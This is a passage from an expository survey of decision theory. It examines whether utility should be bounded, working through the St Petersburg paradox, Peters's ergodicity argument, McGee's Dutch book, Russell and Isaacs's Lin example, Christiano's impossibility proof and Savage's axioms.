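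His argument needs repeated play, as he says himself, but the game is usually a single offer. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory covers single choices without any assumption about time. They also describe two ways of investing $10,000 for three rounds. The first divides the investor's wealth by 1,000 every round and leaves a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies it by 10 each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by a 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. It leaves $10 million with a probability above 0.999. Measured in powers of ten, the average growth rate is −3 for the first investment and about −19 for the second, so under Peters's rule the investor should choose the first, which is certain to ruin them.

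Maximizing expected logarithmic utility leads to the same choice, because the formula is the same. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a tiny chance of having almost nothing can outweigh a near-certain fortune. The example is therefore an objection to Peters and also a reason to put a floor on utility.

Peters needs the unbounded logarithm, so he also has to answer Menger. In *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) he points out that the prizes in Menger's example depend on the player's wealth, and even the smallest is about 6.4 times that wealth. Someone who paid their whole fortune for a ticket would therefore be certain to make a profit, though Menger thought that no normal person would risk a fortune on this game. Peters also accuses Menger of leaving out the price of the ticket. On a logarithmic scale, losing everything is infinitely bad, so the player refuses any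 price that could leave them with nothing. In Menger's game, that rules out prices of about 7.4 times their wealth or more.

Peters is right that there is a limit to what this player would pay, but the limit is still alarmingly high. In the game with prizes of $7.39, $54.60, $2,981 and so on, a player who has $1,000 and can borrow a little more would accept a price of $1,007.38. They would then have a 1-in-2 chance of ending up with one cent and a 1-in-4 chance of ending up with about $47. Peters concedes that real people would be ill-advised to follow the rule literally in games like these.

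His objection also fails for other unbounded functions. The square root of wealth falls only to 0 when the money is gone, so a player with this utility function would give up a whole fortune for a game with prizes of $4, $16, $64 and so on. Unbounded utility causes trouble even without a ticket price. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that a player with logarithmic utility prefers even a tiny fraction of a game with prizes like those in the first table to any sure sum. If we divide all those prizes by a million, the player has a 15-in-16 chance of winning less than $9, yet prefers the game to a sure billion dollars.

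### Measuring from the break-even point

In *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox*, Muller and Marwala (2019) try to resolve the paradox by using the break-even point as the reference point for value. At the start, this is the option of not playing. They treat each possible number of tosses as a position the player could choose. With prizes of 1, 2, 4 and so on, every position has an expected payoff of 1/2. Going from not playing to one toss gains the player 1/2, but going from one toss to two gains nothing and takes longer. They conclude that a rational player would choose the shortest game.

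However, the player decides only whether to buy a ticket, and the coin determines the number of tosses. The expected payoffs of 1/2 are parts of one sum, so a ticket includes all of them. If the player could set a maximum of k tosses, the expected prize would be k/2. Raising the maximum by one toss would always add another 1/2, so the player would have no reason to stop raising it.

Measuring utility from the break-even point also cannot make an infinite value finite. If not playing has a utility of u₀, measuring from there subtracts u₀ from every result and therefore from the average, which stays infinite. Counting losses double makes no difference, because the player can never lose more than the price of the ticket. The 1992 version of prospect theory also measures value from a reference point, but it gives small probabilities extra weight. With Kahneman and Tversky's own estimates, that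 extra weight makes even the original game infinitely valuable.

Muller and Marwala list bounded utility as the first condition for avoiding the paradox. Their second condition is that a decision should leave the agent better off than doing nothing. For an agent whose utility is the number of dollars it has, buying a ticket meets the second condition in expectation at any finite price, so only the bound prevents the paradox.

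### From money to everything else

Reluctance to pay for the original game is evidence only about how people value money, and it is weak evidence. An agent with logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, values the game at $4, and an agent with the bounded utility x/(x + 10) values it at $4.31. An experimenter could hardly tell these agents apart by their bids, and bidders might also bid low because they ignore the smallest probabilities or doubt that the bank would pay.

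Menger's kind of game does distinguish between these agents, but only with prizes so large that money loses its usual meaning. The fifth prize, $79 trillion, is close to the value of everything the world produced in 2020. The sixth is more than ten trillion times as large. Someone may value the sixth and seventh prizes equally just because the seventh would buy nothing more. This is a good reason to put a ceiling on the utility of money, but it doesn't apply to years of life or to the number of people saved.

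Decision theorists often avoid the difficulty by stating the prizes in units of utility, with 2 units if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, and so on. The game then has infinite expected utility by definition. But people have no experience of such prizes, so it is hard to know what they would refuse. For an agent whose utility never exceeds 1,000, the prize for a first head on the tenth toss, 1,024 units, doesn't exist. Anyone who assumes that the next prize can always be supplied is therefore assuming that utility has no ceiling.

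Some philosophers accept that the game has infinite value. Hájek and Harris Nover consider a version that stops after ten tosses and pays nothing if no head has appeared. With prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, it has an expected utility of 10. Each extra toss allowed adds 1, so a limit of eleven tosses gives 11. The full game is at least as good as every limited version however the coin lands, and sometimes better. By dominance, it is therefore worth more than any finite amount. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) goes further and assigns the game a definite infinite number.

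We need a further premise to get from the game to a bound on utility in general. One candidate is that every good, like money, has a point beyond which more of it adds almost nothing. Another is Aumann's judgement that, below some probability, no prize of any kind would justify staking a long and happy life. The second premise is enough without the game, because it directly denies recklessness. It is most convincing when the prize goes to the person who takes the risk. But someone who stakes their own life on a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million strangers may seem admirable, and a general ceiling requires that, at some smaller probability, saving any number of strangers would not justify the risk.

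## Sure losses for agents with unbounded utility

Preferring a St Petersburg ticket to any sure sum is unusual, but that doesn't show that an agent acts against its own interests. The money pump supports this more serious criticism of people with circular preferences, who pay for something they could have kept for free. Agents with unbounded utility can have transitive preferences, but a bookmaker can lead them to a sure loss too.

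### Bets on a coin tossed until tails

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee described a series of bets on a fair coin tossed until it lands tails. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version for a player whose utility is the number of dollars they have. The table shows the first few bets. An empty cell means no money changes hands.

| | Never tails | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 |
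|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | | −4 | +9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | | −10 | +21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | | −22 | +45 |
| Bet 5 | | | | | −46 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 1 is clearly good, since the chance that the coin never lands tails is zero. The player is twice as likely to lose each later bet as to win it, but the prize is more than twice the possible loss. Bet 2 has an expected value of 9/4 − 4/2 = 1/4, bet 3 has an expected value of 1/8, and so on. A player who judges each bet by its expected utility therefore accepts them all. But if the first tails comes on toss 3, the player wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4, for a net loss of $1. The net loss is the same whichever toss lands tails first, so the player is certain to lose $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

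The next table shows how the player's position changes as they accept more bets.

| Bets accepted | Largest prize | Chance of winning it | Chance of losing 1 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 93 | 1/32 | 15/16 | 1.969 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 1/1,024 | 511/512 | 1.999 |
| 20 | 3,145,725 | about 1 in a million | over 99.999% | just under 2 |
| All | none | 0 | 1 | −1 |

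Each new bet roughly doubles the largest prize and halves the chance of winning it. After any finite number of bets, there is still one large prize that no later bet has cancelled, which keeps the expected value positive. If the player accepts every bet, no such prize remains. In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild (2026) works through McGee's original stakes, which give each bet an expected value of 1. The first thousand bets together are worth 1,000, but the whole series is worth −1.

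Diminishing marginal utility of wealth does not prevent the sure loss. The forum post *Trust in Bayes* points out that the stakes are units of utility, so the bets work for any utility function that grows without limit. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of wealth, for example, a gain of 3 units multiplies the player's wealth by 1,000 and a loss of 4 divides it by 10,000. The sure loss of 1 unit then takes away nine-tenths of their wealth.

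A ceiling on utility stops the series. Suppose nothing could raise the player's utility by more than 100 units. The player can accept the first five bets, whose largest prize is 93. To guarantee a loss, the sixth bet must take back more than 93 if the first tails comes on toss 5. A first tails on toss 5 is twice as likely as one on toss 6, so the sixth bet is favourable only if its prize exceeds 186. The ceiling rules out such a prize, so the player refuses the sixth bet and keeps the first five, which have a positive expected value.

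Lopez-Wild gives the general reason why favourable bets cannot add up to a sure loss if the player's total winnings and losses stay within fixed limits, however many bets they accept. The expected value of the whole series is then the limit of the expected values of its first n bets.

### Whether the number of choices is to blame

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that McGee's bets reveal anything wrong with unbounded utility. They compare the bets to a puzzle called Trumped, in which Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory and God offers him a deal. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he can spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends one more day in Hell. He keeps accepting such offers every evening, so he spends eternity in Hell.

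He would accept every deal even if his utility were bounded. After n deals, he is due a total of n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven, a net gain of n days. If this gain has a utility of n/(n + 10), his utility never reaches 1, but each further deal still raises it. An infinite series of choices can therefore ruin an agent with bounded utility too.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that infinitely many deals can be bad together even if each is good on its own. A player who must choose among all of McGee's bets at once should therefore compare whole sets of bets. Taking the first million is better than taking none, which is better than taking all of them. There is no best set, because the player could always improve on a finite run of bets by adding the next one, but this is no reason to take them all.

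If the bets come one at a time, the result depends on whether the player can commit to a plan they cannot later abandon. If they can, they can decide in advance to take a million bets and then stop. Otherwise, they will find after a million bets that the next one is also favourable. If they are also sure that their present choice has no influence on their later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires them to take every bet. They blame the resulting loss on the player's inability to commit, not on the player's values.

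*Money-Pump Arguments* disputes this. In its version of the problem, an exploiter offers larger and larger sums, and the player can stop at any point and keep the latest one. A player who never stops has to give everything back and pay a little extra. If rationality required accepting every offer, a player with foresight would see that accepting the first offer leads to a loss and refusing it does not, so they should refuse it. Rationality therefore cannot require accepting every offer.

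The proof works because refusing an offer ends the series, but McGee's bets continue whatever the player does. If the player is going to take all the later bets, refusing bet 1 leaves equal chances of losing 4 and losing 1. Taking it limits the loss to 1, so a player who foresees this has no reason to refuse.

Pruss (2022), in *Expected utility maximization*, describes a series of gambles in which the sure loss appears after a finite time. On day n, a player can give up half a unit of utility for a 1-in-2ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ units. The expected prize is always 1 unit, so each gamble has an expected net gain of half a unit. But the chances of winning shrink so fast that a player who accepts every day will, with probability 1, win only a finite number of times. After the last win they lose half a unit every day, and from some later day on, their total losses exceed their total winnings.

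However, nobody can name that day in advance, and over any fixed number of days the gambles have a positive expected value. From day 101 to day 200, for example, their total expected value is 50 units, although the player has less than a 1-in-2¹⁰⁰ chance of winning anything and will otherwise lose 50. Pruss thinks it quite reasonable to refuse. This is a forceful objection to recklessness, but someone who already accepts recklessness can reply that a tiny chance of a large enough prize is worth taking, whereas they would find a sure loss harder to dismiss.

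### Lin's two choices

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a sure loss that takes only two choices. Lin values every extra dollar equally, however many she has. She owns a St Petersburg ticket, A, and doesn't yet know what it will pay. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 and ticket B, for the same game with a different coin, in exchange for A. The round trip costs $50. Swapping would leave Lin with B and an extra $50, which she prefers to A, so she goes.

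On the stranger's porch, Lin reads that the coin for ticket B first landed heads on the fourth toss. B is therefore worth $16, and the swap would bring her $116. But she still values A more than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

Lin's loss didn't depend on luck. Ticket B was certain to pay some finite sum, and she would have kept A whatever that sum was. She was bound to end up with A but $50 poorer, when she could have kept both A and the $50 by staying at home.

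Russell and Isaacs show that the story doesn't depend on Lin preferring B and $50 to A, a preference that may seem odd when both tickets are worth more to her than any sum of money. If she doesn't have this preference, and her preferences are complete, she finds A at least as good as B and $50, which she prefers to B alone. She therefore prefers A and $50 to B, and the same thing happens with the tickets exchanged.

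If Lin predicts that she will refuse to swap, she can avoid the loss by staying at home. But in a second version by Russell and Isaacs, her foresight leads to a loss. The stranger is now coming to Lin's house to tell her the result of her own ticket, A. She can then pay $100 to swap A for B. She knows that she will accept, because A's result will be a finite sum and B will still be worth more than that. For now, though, she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100. She therefore pays $50 to cancel the visit, although she could have let the stranger in and kept A for free.

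A seller who controls the coins could also exploit Lin repeatedly. Once she knows what her ticket will pay, she will exchange it for a new one and add any finite sum the seller asks for. The seller can then reveal the result of the new ticket and offer her another.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's loss to a mismatch between what she prefers now and what she would prefer after learning more. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the Sure Thing Principle to rule out such mismatches. If you would find B at least as good as A whether or not some event happens, you should find B at least as good as A before you know whether it happens. Russell and Isaacs extend this principle from finitely many cases to an infinite list of them.

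Their Countable Sure Thing Principle applies to any list of cases in which each case has a positive probability and exactly one must occur. If B is at least as good as A given each case, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also better than A given at least one of the cases, then B is better overall.

Lin's preferences violate this principle. We can divide the possibilities by what ticket A will pay ($2, $4, $8 and so on). In each case A is worth a known finite sum and Lin prefers the unknown ticket B, so by the principle she should prefer B to A. If we instead divide the possibilities by what B will pay, she prefers A in each case, so she should also prefer A to B, but she cannot strictly prefer each ticket to the other.

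An agent that maximises a bounded utility function never faces this conflict. Its expected utility for a ticket is the probability-weighted average of the expected utilities it would have after learning each possible result. If one option has the higher expected utility after every result, it also has the higher average. This reasoning requires finite averages, which Lin does not have.

The principle doesn't by itself require utility to be bounded. Russell and Isaacs show that it rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. Someone who considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park can still satisfy it. But if utilities are ordinary numbers with no upper limit, there is always a prize at least twice as good as the last, so the principle rules out unbounded utilities of this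 kind.

Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting Savage's finite version of the principle also apply to the infinite one. Someone who violates either version may pay to avoid free information, as Lin does when she cancels the visit. They may also reject good advice. Suppose a friend who shares Lin's values knows what ticket B will pay but isn't allowed to tell her. The friend would advise her to keep A, whatever B pays, but before leaving home Lin would still rather swap.

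Arntzenius and colleagues' point about infinitely many choices doesn't help Lin. In McGee's series every set of bets has a better alternative, so it seems unfair to blame the player for not choosing a better one. But Lin has only three plans: stay at home, go and swap, or go and keep A. Staying at home is certain to turn out better than going and keeping A, and neither of the other plans is certain to turn out better than staying.

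Their point about binding does apply to Lin. If she could commit to swapping before she left home, she would end up with B and an extra $50, as she wanted. Arntzenius and colleagues say much the same about a two-round game in which a rational player loses two cents because they cannot control their later self. Russell and Isaacs object that this excuse has nothing to do with infinity, and would equally excuse people who lose money through an ordinary series of choices, such as the academic who pays the dean to get back a contract they already had.

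### The same argument against two kinds of agent

Lin, like the academic, pays for something she could have kept for free, so anyone who uses money pumps to defend transitivity seems committed to rejecting unbounded utility.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, examine infinite series of choices like those in Trumped. They find that agents with no obvious fault in their preferences are open to a money pump, much as if those preferences were intransitive. They conclude that if neither binding nor a better account of deliberation solves the problem, money pump arguments are invalid. Transitivity would then need another defence.

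*Money-Pump Arguments* avoids the conflict by defending expected utility only for prospects with a finite number of possible outcomes, which excludes St Petersburg tickets. According to a note in the book, extending the theory to infinitely many outcomes takes a further requirement. It applies to two gambles that each have an infinite list of prizes, which can themselves be gambles, with matching probabilities. If each prize in the first gamble is at least as good as the corresponding prize in the second, the first gamble must be at least as good as the second.

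Lin cannot satisfy this requirement, though it sounds harmless. A St Petersburg ticket with $1 added to every prize pays $3, $5, $9 and so on. Lin would rather have an ordinary ticket than any one of these sums. If we replace each sum with an ordinary ticket, the resulting gamble gives her an ordinary ticket however the coin lands, so it is equivalent to an ordinary ticket. The requirement therefore implies that an ordinary ticket is at least as good as one that always pays $1 more, which contradicts dominance.

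A defender of transitivity who wants to keep unbounded utility has to explain why the rules should change when the number of outcomes is infinite. Russell and Isaacs see no reason why they should. They point out that someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything they might see. But they are not sure what to think, because they find some preferences that require unbounded utility perfectly sensible, especially preferences about saving large numbers of people.

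### Ways out, and whether they also excuse circular preferences

One way to avoid the sure loss is resolute choice, which means choosing a plan and sticking to it even if it later looks bad. A resolute Lin would take the $116 even though she now values her own ticket more. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only one decision, the choice of a plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it once the original reasons for it are gone.

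Resolute choice protects people with circular preferences just as well, since the academic can resolve to refuse all the dean's offers. It suits Lin slightly better, because she has a plan that she prefers to staying at home, whereas for each of the three contracts there is another that the academic prefers. But any plan that avoids paying will defeat the dean. The forum post *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies the premise that resolute people reject, which is that the rationality of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach. An agent can satisfy this premise and remember everything, as long as it treats missed opportunities as irrelevant to what it should do now, so the post is wrong to take the premise to mean that agents have no memory.

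Another response is to deny that rationality places any demands on a series of choices. Some philosophers compare a person at two different times to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for them and both end up worse off. On this view, Lin was right to go and right to keep her ticket, but the academic was also right to accept each trade, since each brought a contract they preferred.

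This response may not work for either Lin or the academic. Russell and Isaacs suggest asking what Lin wants before she leaves home, without judging the series as a whole. She wants her later self to swap the tickets, but for each sum that B might pay, she also wants her later self to keep A if B pays that sum. These preferences already conflict at a single time. The academic's three preferences are also circular before the dean makes any offer, although philosophers disagree about whether circular preferences are irrational in themselves.

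A third possibility is to restrict which gambles count, which does treat the two kinds of agent differently. The dean needs only three contracts and a small fee, while McGee's bets require unlimited stakes and Lin's tickets require unlimited prizes. In defending a rule about probabilities, Lopez-Wild counts only series of bets in which the expected value of the first n bets approaches that of the whole series as n grows, and he notes that real bookmakers have limited funds. McGee's bets fail this test. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had argued that, because the loss is unavoidable, these bets cannot show that anyone is irrational, and Lopez-Wild agrees.

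That reasoning shows that the player's probabilities aren't at fault, because a player with unbounded utility would accept each bet even if their probabilities were impeccable. It doesn't rule out a fault in the player's utilities, because a player whose utility has a ceiling refuses the sixth bet and avoids the loss. The loss is unavoidable only if we assume unbounded utility.

Restricting the gambles also conflicts with the money pump argument's premise that even very unlikely situations count. A defender of transitivity could weaken this premise to cover only situations that the agent thinks might arise. Lin would still have to be certain that nobody will ever offer her a St Petersburg ticket, because even a tiny chance of getting one has infinite expected utility for her. Once she learned the ticket's result, she would pay any finite sum to replace the ticket. The academic cannot escape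 in the same way, because any dean could make the three offers.

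## Impossibility proofs, and theories that keep utility unbounded

McGee's player and Lin, the owner of a St Petersburg ticket, lose out over a series of choices, so a defender of unbounded utility can blame their losses on the series rather than on their utilities. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published a short proof that avoids this reply because it involves no trades or later choices. It shows that anyone who has unbounded utility and accepts a natural form of dominance must rank some gamble below itself.

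### A gamble that is worse than itself

The proof uses three conditions. "A < B" means that B is better than A.

- Antisymmetry: A < B and B < A are never both true.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless list of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. X₁ is worse than an even chance of X₂ or X₀, X₂ is worse than an even chance of X₄ or X₀, and so on. X₀ is also worse than an even chance of X₁ or X₀.
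- Dominance: if each prospect in one list is better than the matching prospect in another, a gamble over the better list is better than a gamble over the other with the same probabilities. The lists may be infinite.

An agent whose utility is the number of years it lives meets the second condition with outcomes of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27 years, and so on. For example, an even chance of 9 years or 0 years is worth 4.5 years, which is more than a certain 3 years.

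The proof takes four steps:

1. Let X∞ be a gamble that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on: X∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …
2. Divide the half chance of X₀ into chances of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and pair one piece with each of the other outcomes: X∞ = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₄) + … Every outcome keeps its probability, so this is the same gamble.
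3. Compare the two descriptions term by term. By the second condition, each term in the new description is better than the matching term in the old one.
4. By dominance, X∞ < X∞. Antisymmetry rules this out, because it would make X∞ both better and worse than itself.

The table shows the comparison in step 3 for years of life.

| Probability | Term in step 1 | Worth | Term in step 2 | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
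| 1/2 | 0 years | 0 | Even chance of 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 year | 1 | Even chance of 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 years | 3 | Even chance of 0 or 9 | 4.5 |
| 1/16 | 9 years | 9 | Even chance of 0 or 27 | 13.5 |

The proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, can compare every pair of prospects, or has transitive preferences. People who reject transitivity can avoid the conclusion of Beckstead and Thomas's argument about the devil's offers. Christiano starts from a similar idea, that a large enough prize makes up for a fixed cut in its probability, but doesn't need to link a long chain of comparisons. Giving up transitivity therefore doesn't let us keep utility unbounded if dominance holds for infinite lists.

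### Arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad outcomes

Someone might reject dominance for gambles like X∞ on the grounds that an infinitely good prospect cannot get any better. Christiano responds to this objection with a second proof that uses a weaker form of dominance. Under this weaker form, a gamble is worse than a particular outcome if every part of the gamble is worse than that outcome, and better if every part is better.

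This proof requires outcomes that are arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose that the baseline has a utility of 0 and a gamble has these prizes:

| Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 1/8 | 9 | 1.125 |
| 1/16 | −27 | −1.6875 |
| 1/32 | 81 | 2.53125 |

If we group the prizes in pairs starting with the first, 1 with −3, 9 with −27, and so on, every pair has a negative total, so the gamble is worse than the baseline. If we instead leave the first prize by itself and pair −3 with 9, −27 with 81, and so on, every group has a positive total, and the gamble is better than the baseline.

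An agent that counts only unmet needs has a best outcome but no worst one, so it avoids this contradiction. The first proof still applies to it, because that proof also works for a list of outcomes that get worse and worse.

A third version uses a gamble G with prizes of 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize, weighted by its probability, exactly offsets the one before. G seems to be worth 0 if we pair the prizes starting with the first, but 1/2 if we leave the first by itself and pair the rest. The argument assumes transitivity and that a gamble is as good as some outcome if each of its parts is exactly as good as that outcome. It does not assume dominance.

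Christiano considers bounding utility the easiest solution. For someone whose preferences really are unbounded, he suggests giving up the idea of ranking probability distributions, but he offers no replacement.

### How Savage's axioms force a bound

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from seven conditions on its preferences. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage and the mathematician Peter Fishburn later discovered that these conditions imply that utility is bounded, which Savage hadn't foreseen. Savage noted this in his second edition in 1972.

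Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane trace the bound to the seventh condition, P7, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. The first six conditions are enough for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and they allow unbounded utility. P7 extends the theory to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, describes it as requiring a gamble's value to lie between the values of its possible outcomes. More exactly, if one gamble is at least as good as every possible outcome of another, it is at least as good as the other gamble.

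A St Petersburg ticket shows why P7 conflicts with unbounded utility. Suppose the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility, and we improve the ticket by raising the smallest prize from 2 to 4. The improved ticket pays more if the first toss lands heads and the same otherwise, so it is strictly better by the Sure Thing Principle, another of Savage's conditions. But the original ticket is worth more than any finite prize, and every prize on the improved ticket is finite, so P7 implies that the original is at least as good.

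If utility has an upper bound, the conflict disappears, because a gamble's value is then a finite average of its prizes' utilities and cannot exceed all of them.

P7 looks reasonable. If it fails, a gamble can be better than everything it might lead to, so whoever takes it is certain to be disappointed, as Goodsell remarks. But Savage adopted P7 without knowing that it makes utility bounded, and people who want to keep unbounded utility see the bound as a sign that something is wrong with his axioms.

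### Tickets with identical odds

Expected utility theory normally evaluates a gamble by its prizes and their probabilities. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that this can fail when utility is unbounded. In their example, ticket Z is an ordinary St Petersburg ticket. Tickets X and Y depend on the same coin tosses as Z and on one toss of an extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, X pays twice what Z pays and Y pays 2. If it lands tails, X pays 2 and Y pays twice what Z pays.

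| First head on toss | Z | X if extra coin is heads | Y if extra coin is heads | X if extra coin is tails | Y if extra coin is tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| n | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |

Tickets X, Y and Z each have a 1/2 chance of paying 2, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, and so on. X and Y together always pay exactly 2 more than two copies of Z. If an agent valued the three tickets equally, swapping two copies of Z for X and Y should be worth nothing to it, even though the swap is certain to gain 2.

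This argument assumes that the value of several trades made together is the sum of their separate values. Seidenfeld and colleagues take that assumption from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, whose theory doesn't require utility to be bounded. They conclude that, under this assumption, the preferences of an agent with unbounded utility cannot depend on probabilities and utilities alone.

The trouble doesn't arise in the same way for infinite gambles with a finite expected value. Suppose Z pays n instead of 2ⁿ, so its expected value is 2. Let X pay n + 1 if the extra coin is heads and 1 if it is tails, and let Y do the reverse. All three tickets again have the same odds of each payoff, and X and Y together always pay 2 more than Z. If all three have the same value v, then v + v − v = 2, so v must be 2. An agent can therefore value the tickets equally, provided it values each at its expected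 value.

Goodsell uses a pair of tickets like X and Z to argue against the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which Lin's theory also violates. If Z pays 8, X has equal chances of paying 16 or 2, so its expected value is 9. Whatever Z pays, X is worth 1 more in expectation, so the principle implies that X is better. But both tickets have the same chance of each payoff, which seems to make them equally good.

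Goodsell shows that a contradiction remains even if we assume that identical odds mean equal value only for gambles with finitely many prizes, where the assumption is more obvious. He adds a St Petersburg ticket N that depends on a separate set of coins. Suppose we learn that the larger of the prizes on X and N is 8. Each ticket can now pay only 2, 4 or 8, with the same odds for both, so they are equally good. The same is true whatever the larger prize is, so by the Countable Sure Thing Principle X and N are equally good overall. The same reasoning makes Z and N equally good, but the principle also makes X better than Z.

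### A ticket without a fair price

Russell and Isaacs ask how much Lin should bid for a St Petersburg ticket. She values the ticket above every finite sum, so any finite bid is too low. But if she offers something worth more to her than every finite sum, such as a priceless painting or true love, then by dominance she would be better off keeping it, because the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum. Anything she could bid is worth either less than the ticket or more.

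Some gambles lack an exact price only because no existing sum of money matches their value. A one-in-six chance of a dollar is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and no mint makes a coin of that value, though one could. Adding a new outcome would not give the St Petersburg ticket an exact price, because any new outcome would still be worth either no more than some finite sum or more than every finite sum.

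This rules out the common strategy in decision theory of giving every outcome a utility, combining the utilities into a value for each gamble on the same scale, and ranking the gambles by that value. Russell and Isaacs point out that the strategy fails even if utilities can be infinite numbers of some exotic kind. They also prove that, if preferences are complete and transitive, every gamble has a value that some real or imaginary outcome could have exactly when the preferences satisfy Countable Independence, a version of the Countable Sure Thing Principle for gambles with known probabilities. So if Lin's preferences are complete and transitive, the failure is a problem for her as well as for theorists, because her preferences violate Countable Independence even though she can still compare the ticket with anything she is offered.

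### What the proofs rule out

The ordinary Independence condition covers mixtures of finitely many gambles and is compatible with unbounded utility. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) shows that extending the condition to infinite mixtures rules out unbounded real-valued utilities, as the Countable Sure Thing Principle does. If preferences are also continuous, they must have a bounded utility function.

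Without continuity, infinitely valuable outcomes are still possible. Russell proves that complete and transitive preferences satisfy the extended condition exactly when we can represent each outcome by a possibly infinite list of numbers between −1 and 1. To compare two gambles, we compare the expected values of their first numbers, and move to the next number only if those tie. Someone could therefore give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever. But they could not make each day infinitely more important than the day before, because there would be no most important day to put first in the list.

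Unbounded utility is therefore incoherent only under certain conditions. An agent's preferences are contradictory if the utilities of outcomes are finite but have no limit, the agent has to rank every gamble over an infinite list of outcomes, and a comparison that holds in each of infinitely many cases also holds overall. An agent that faces only gambles with finitely many outcomes can maximise an unbounded utility without contradiction. A theory that keeps unbounded utility for infinite gambles too must either leave some of them out or give up a principle for comparing them.

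### Leaving some gambles out

Christiano's proof assumes that the agent must rank X∞. The usual axioms of expected utility require only that the agent can rank any finite mixture of the gambles it ranks. The collection of gambles it ranks can therefore leave out X∞, even if the collection has no best outcome and includes some gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

Wakker revises Savage's theory along these lines. He thinks its real flaw is completeness, the requirement that the agent rank every possible act, rather than P7. In his version, the agent ranks only acts with finite expected utility, all of Savage's other conditions hold, and utility can be unbounded. An act qualifies if a high enough cap on its payoffs changes its value by as little as we like. For example, a gamble that pays n units if the first head comes on toss n has an expected value of 2, and capping its payoffs at 10 lowers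 this by only 0.002. A St Petersburg ticket doesn't qualify, because its value grows without limit as the cap rises. It is worth 11 with payoffs capped at 1,024 and 21 with a cap of about a million.

The theory covers most gambles that statisticians use, including those whose payoffs follow a bell curve, but does not apply to the rest. This matters if an agent cannot be sure of avoiding those other gambles. Christiano observes that a realistic agent who thinks unbounded utilities are possible should give some probability to facing a St Petersburg game. All of its options would then have infinite expected utility, so the theory would cover none of them.

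Jeffrey's objection that nobody could pay the prizes doesn't exclude the game either. Goodsell points out that the expected value is still infinite if the chance of payment falls slowly enough as the prizes grow. If utility rises in proportion to the number of happy lives, Jeffrey also has to assume that the expected number of happy lives is finite. Goodsell considers it optimistic to draw a conclusion about the physical universe from decision theory.

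Another way to exclude the game relies on what people know. The philosophers Martin Smith and Frank Hong hold that whatever an agent knows has probability 1. If you know that a fair coin won't land the same way a hundred times in a row, the largest St Petersburg prizes have probability 0. Goodsell tests this view with a dart thrown at a board. If the dart is certain to hit one of a finite set of points, an agent should bet everything it has on the dart hitting one of them, even if it would win only a chocolate bar. If the dart might hit any of infinitely many separate regions, we can offer a prize of 1/p for hitting a region with probability p. Each region then adds 1 to the expected prize, so the total is again infinite.

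In the forum post *Utility need not be bounded*, Kennaway presents a theory that starts with acts that have finitely many consequences and adds acts with infinitely many only as limits of these. The theory includes the St Petersburg game as a special case with infinite utility. A version that pays 1 more whatever happens also has infinite utility, and neither game is better than the other. The theory leaves out the Pasadena game, in which gains and losses alternate so that the expected value depends on the order in which we add them up.

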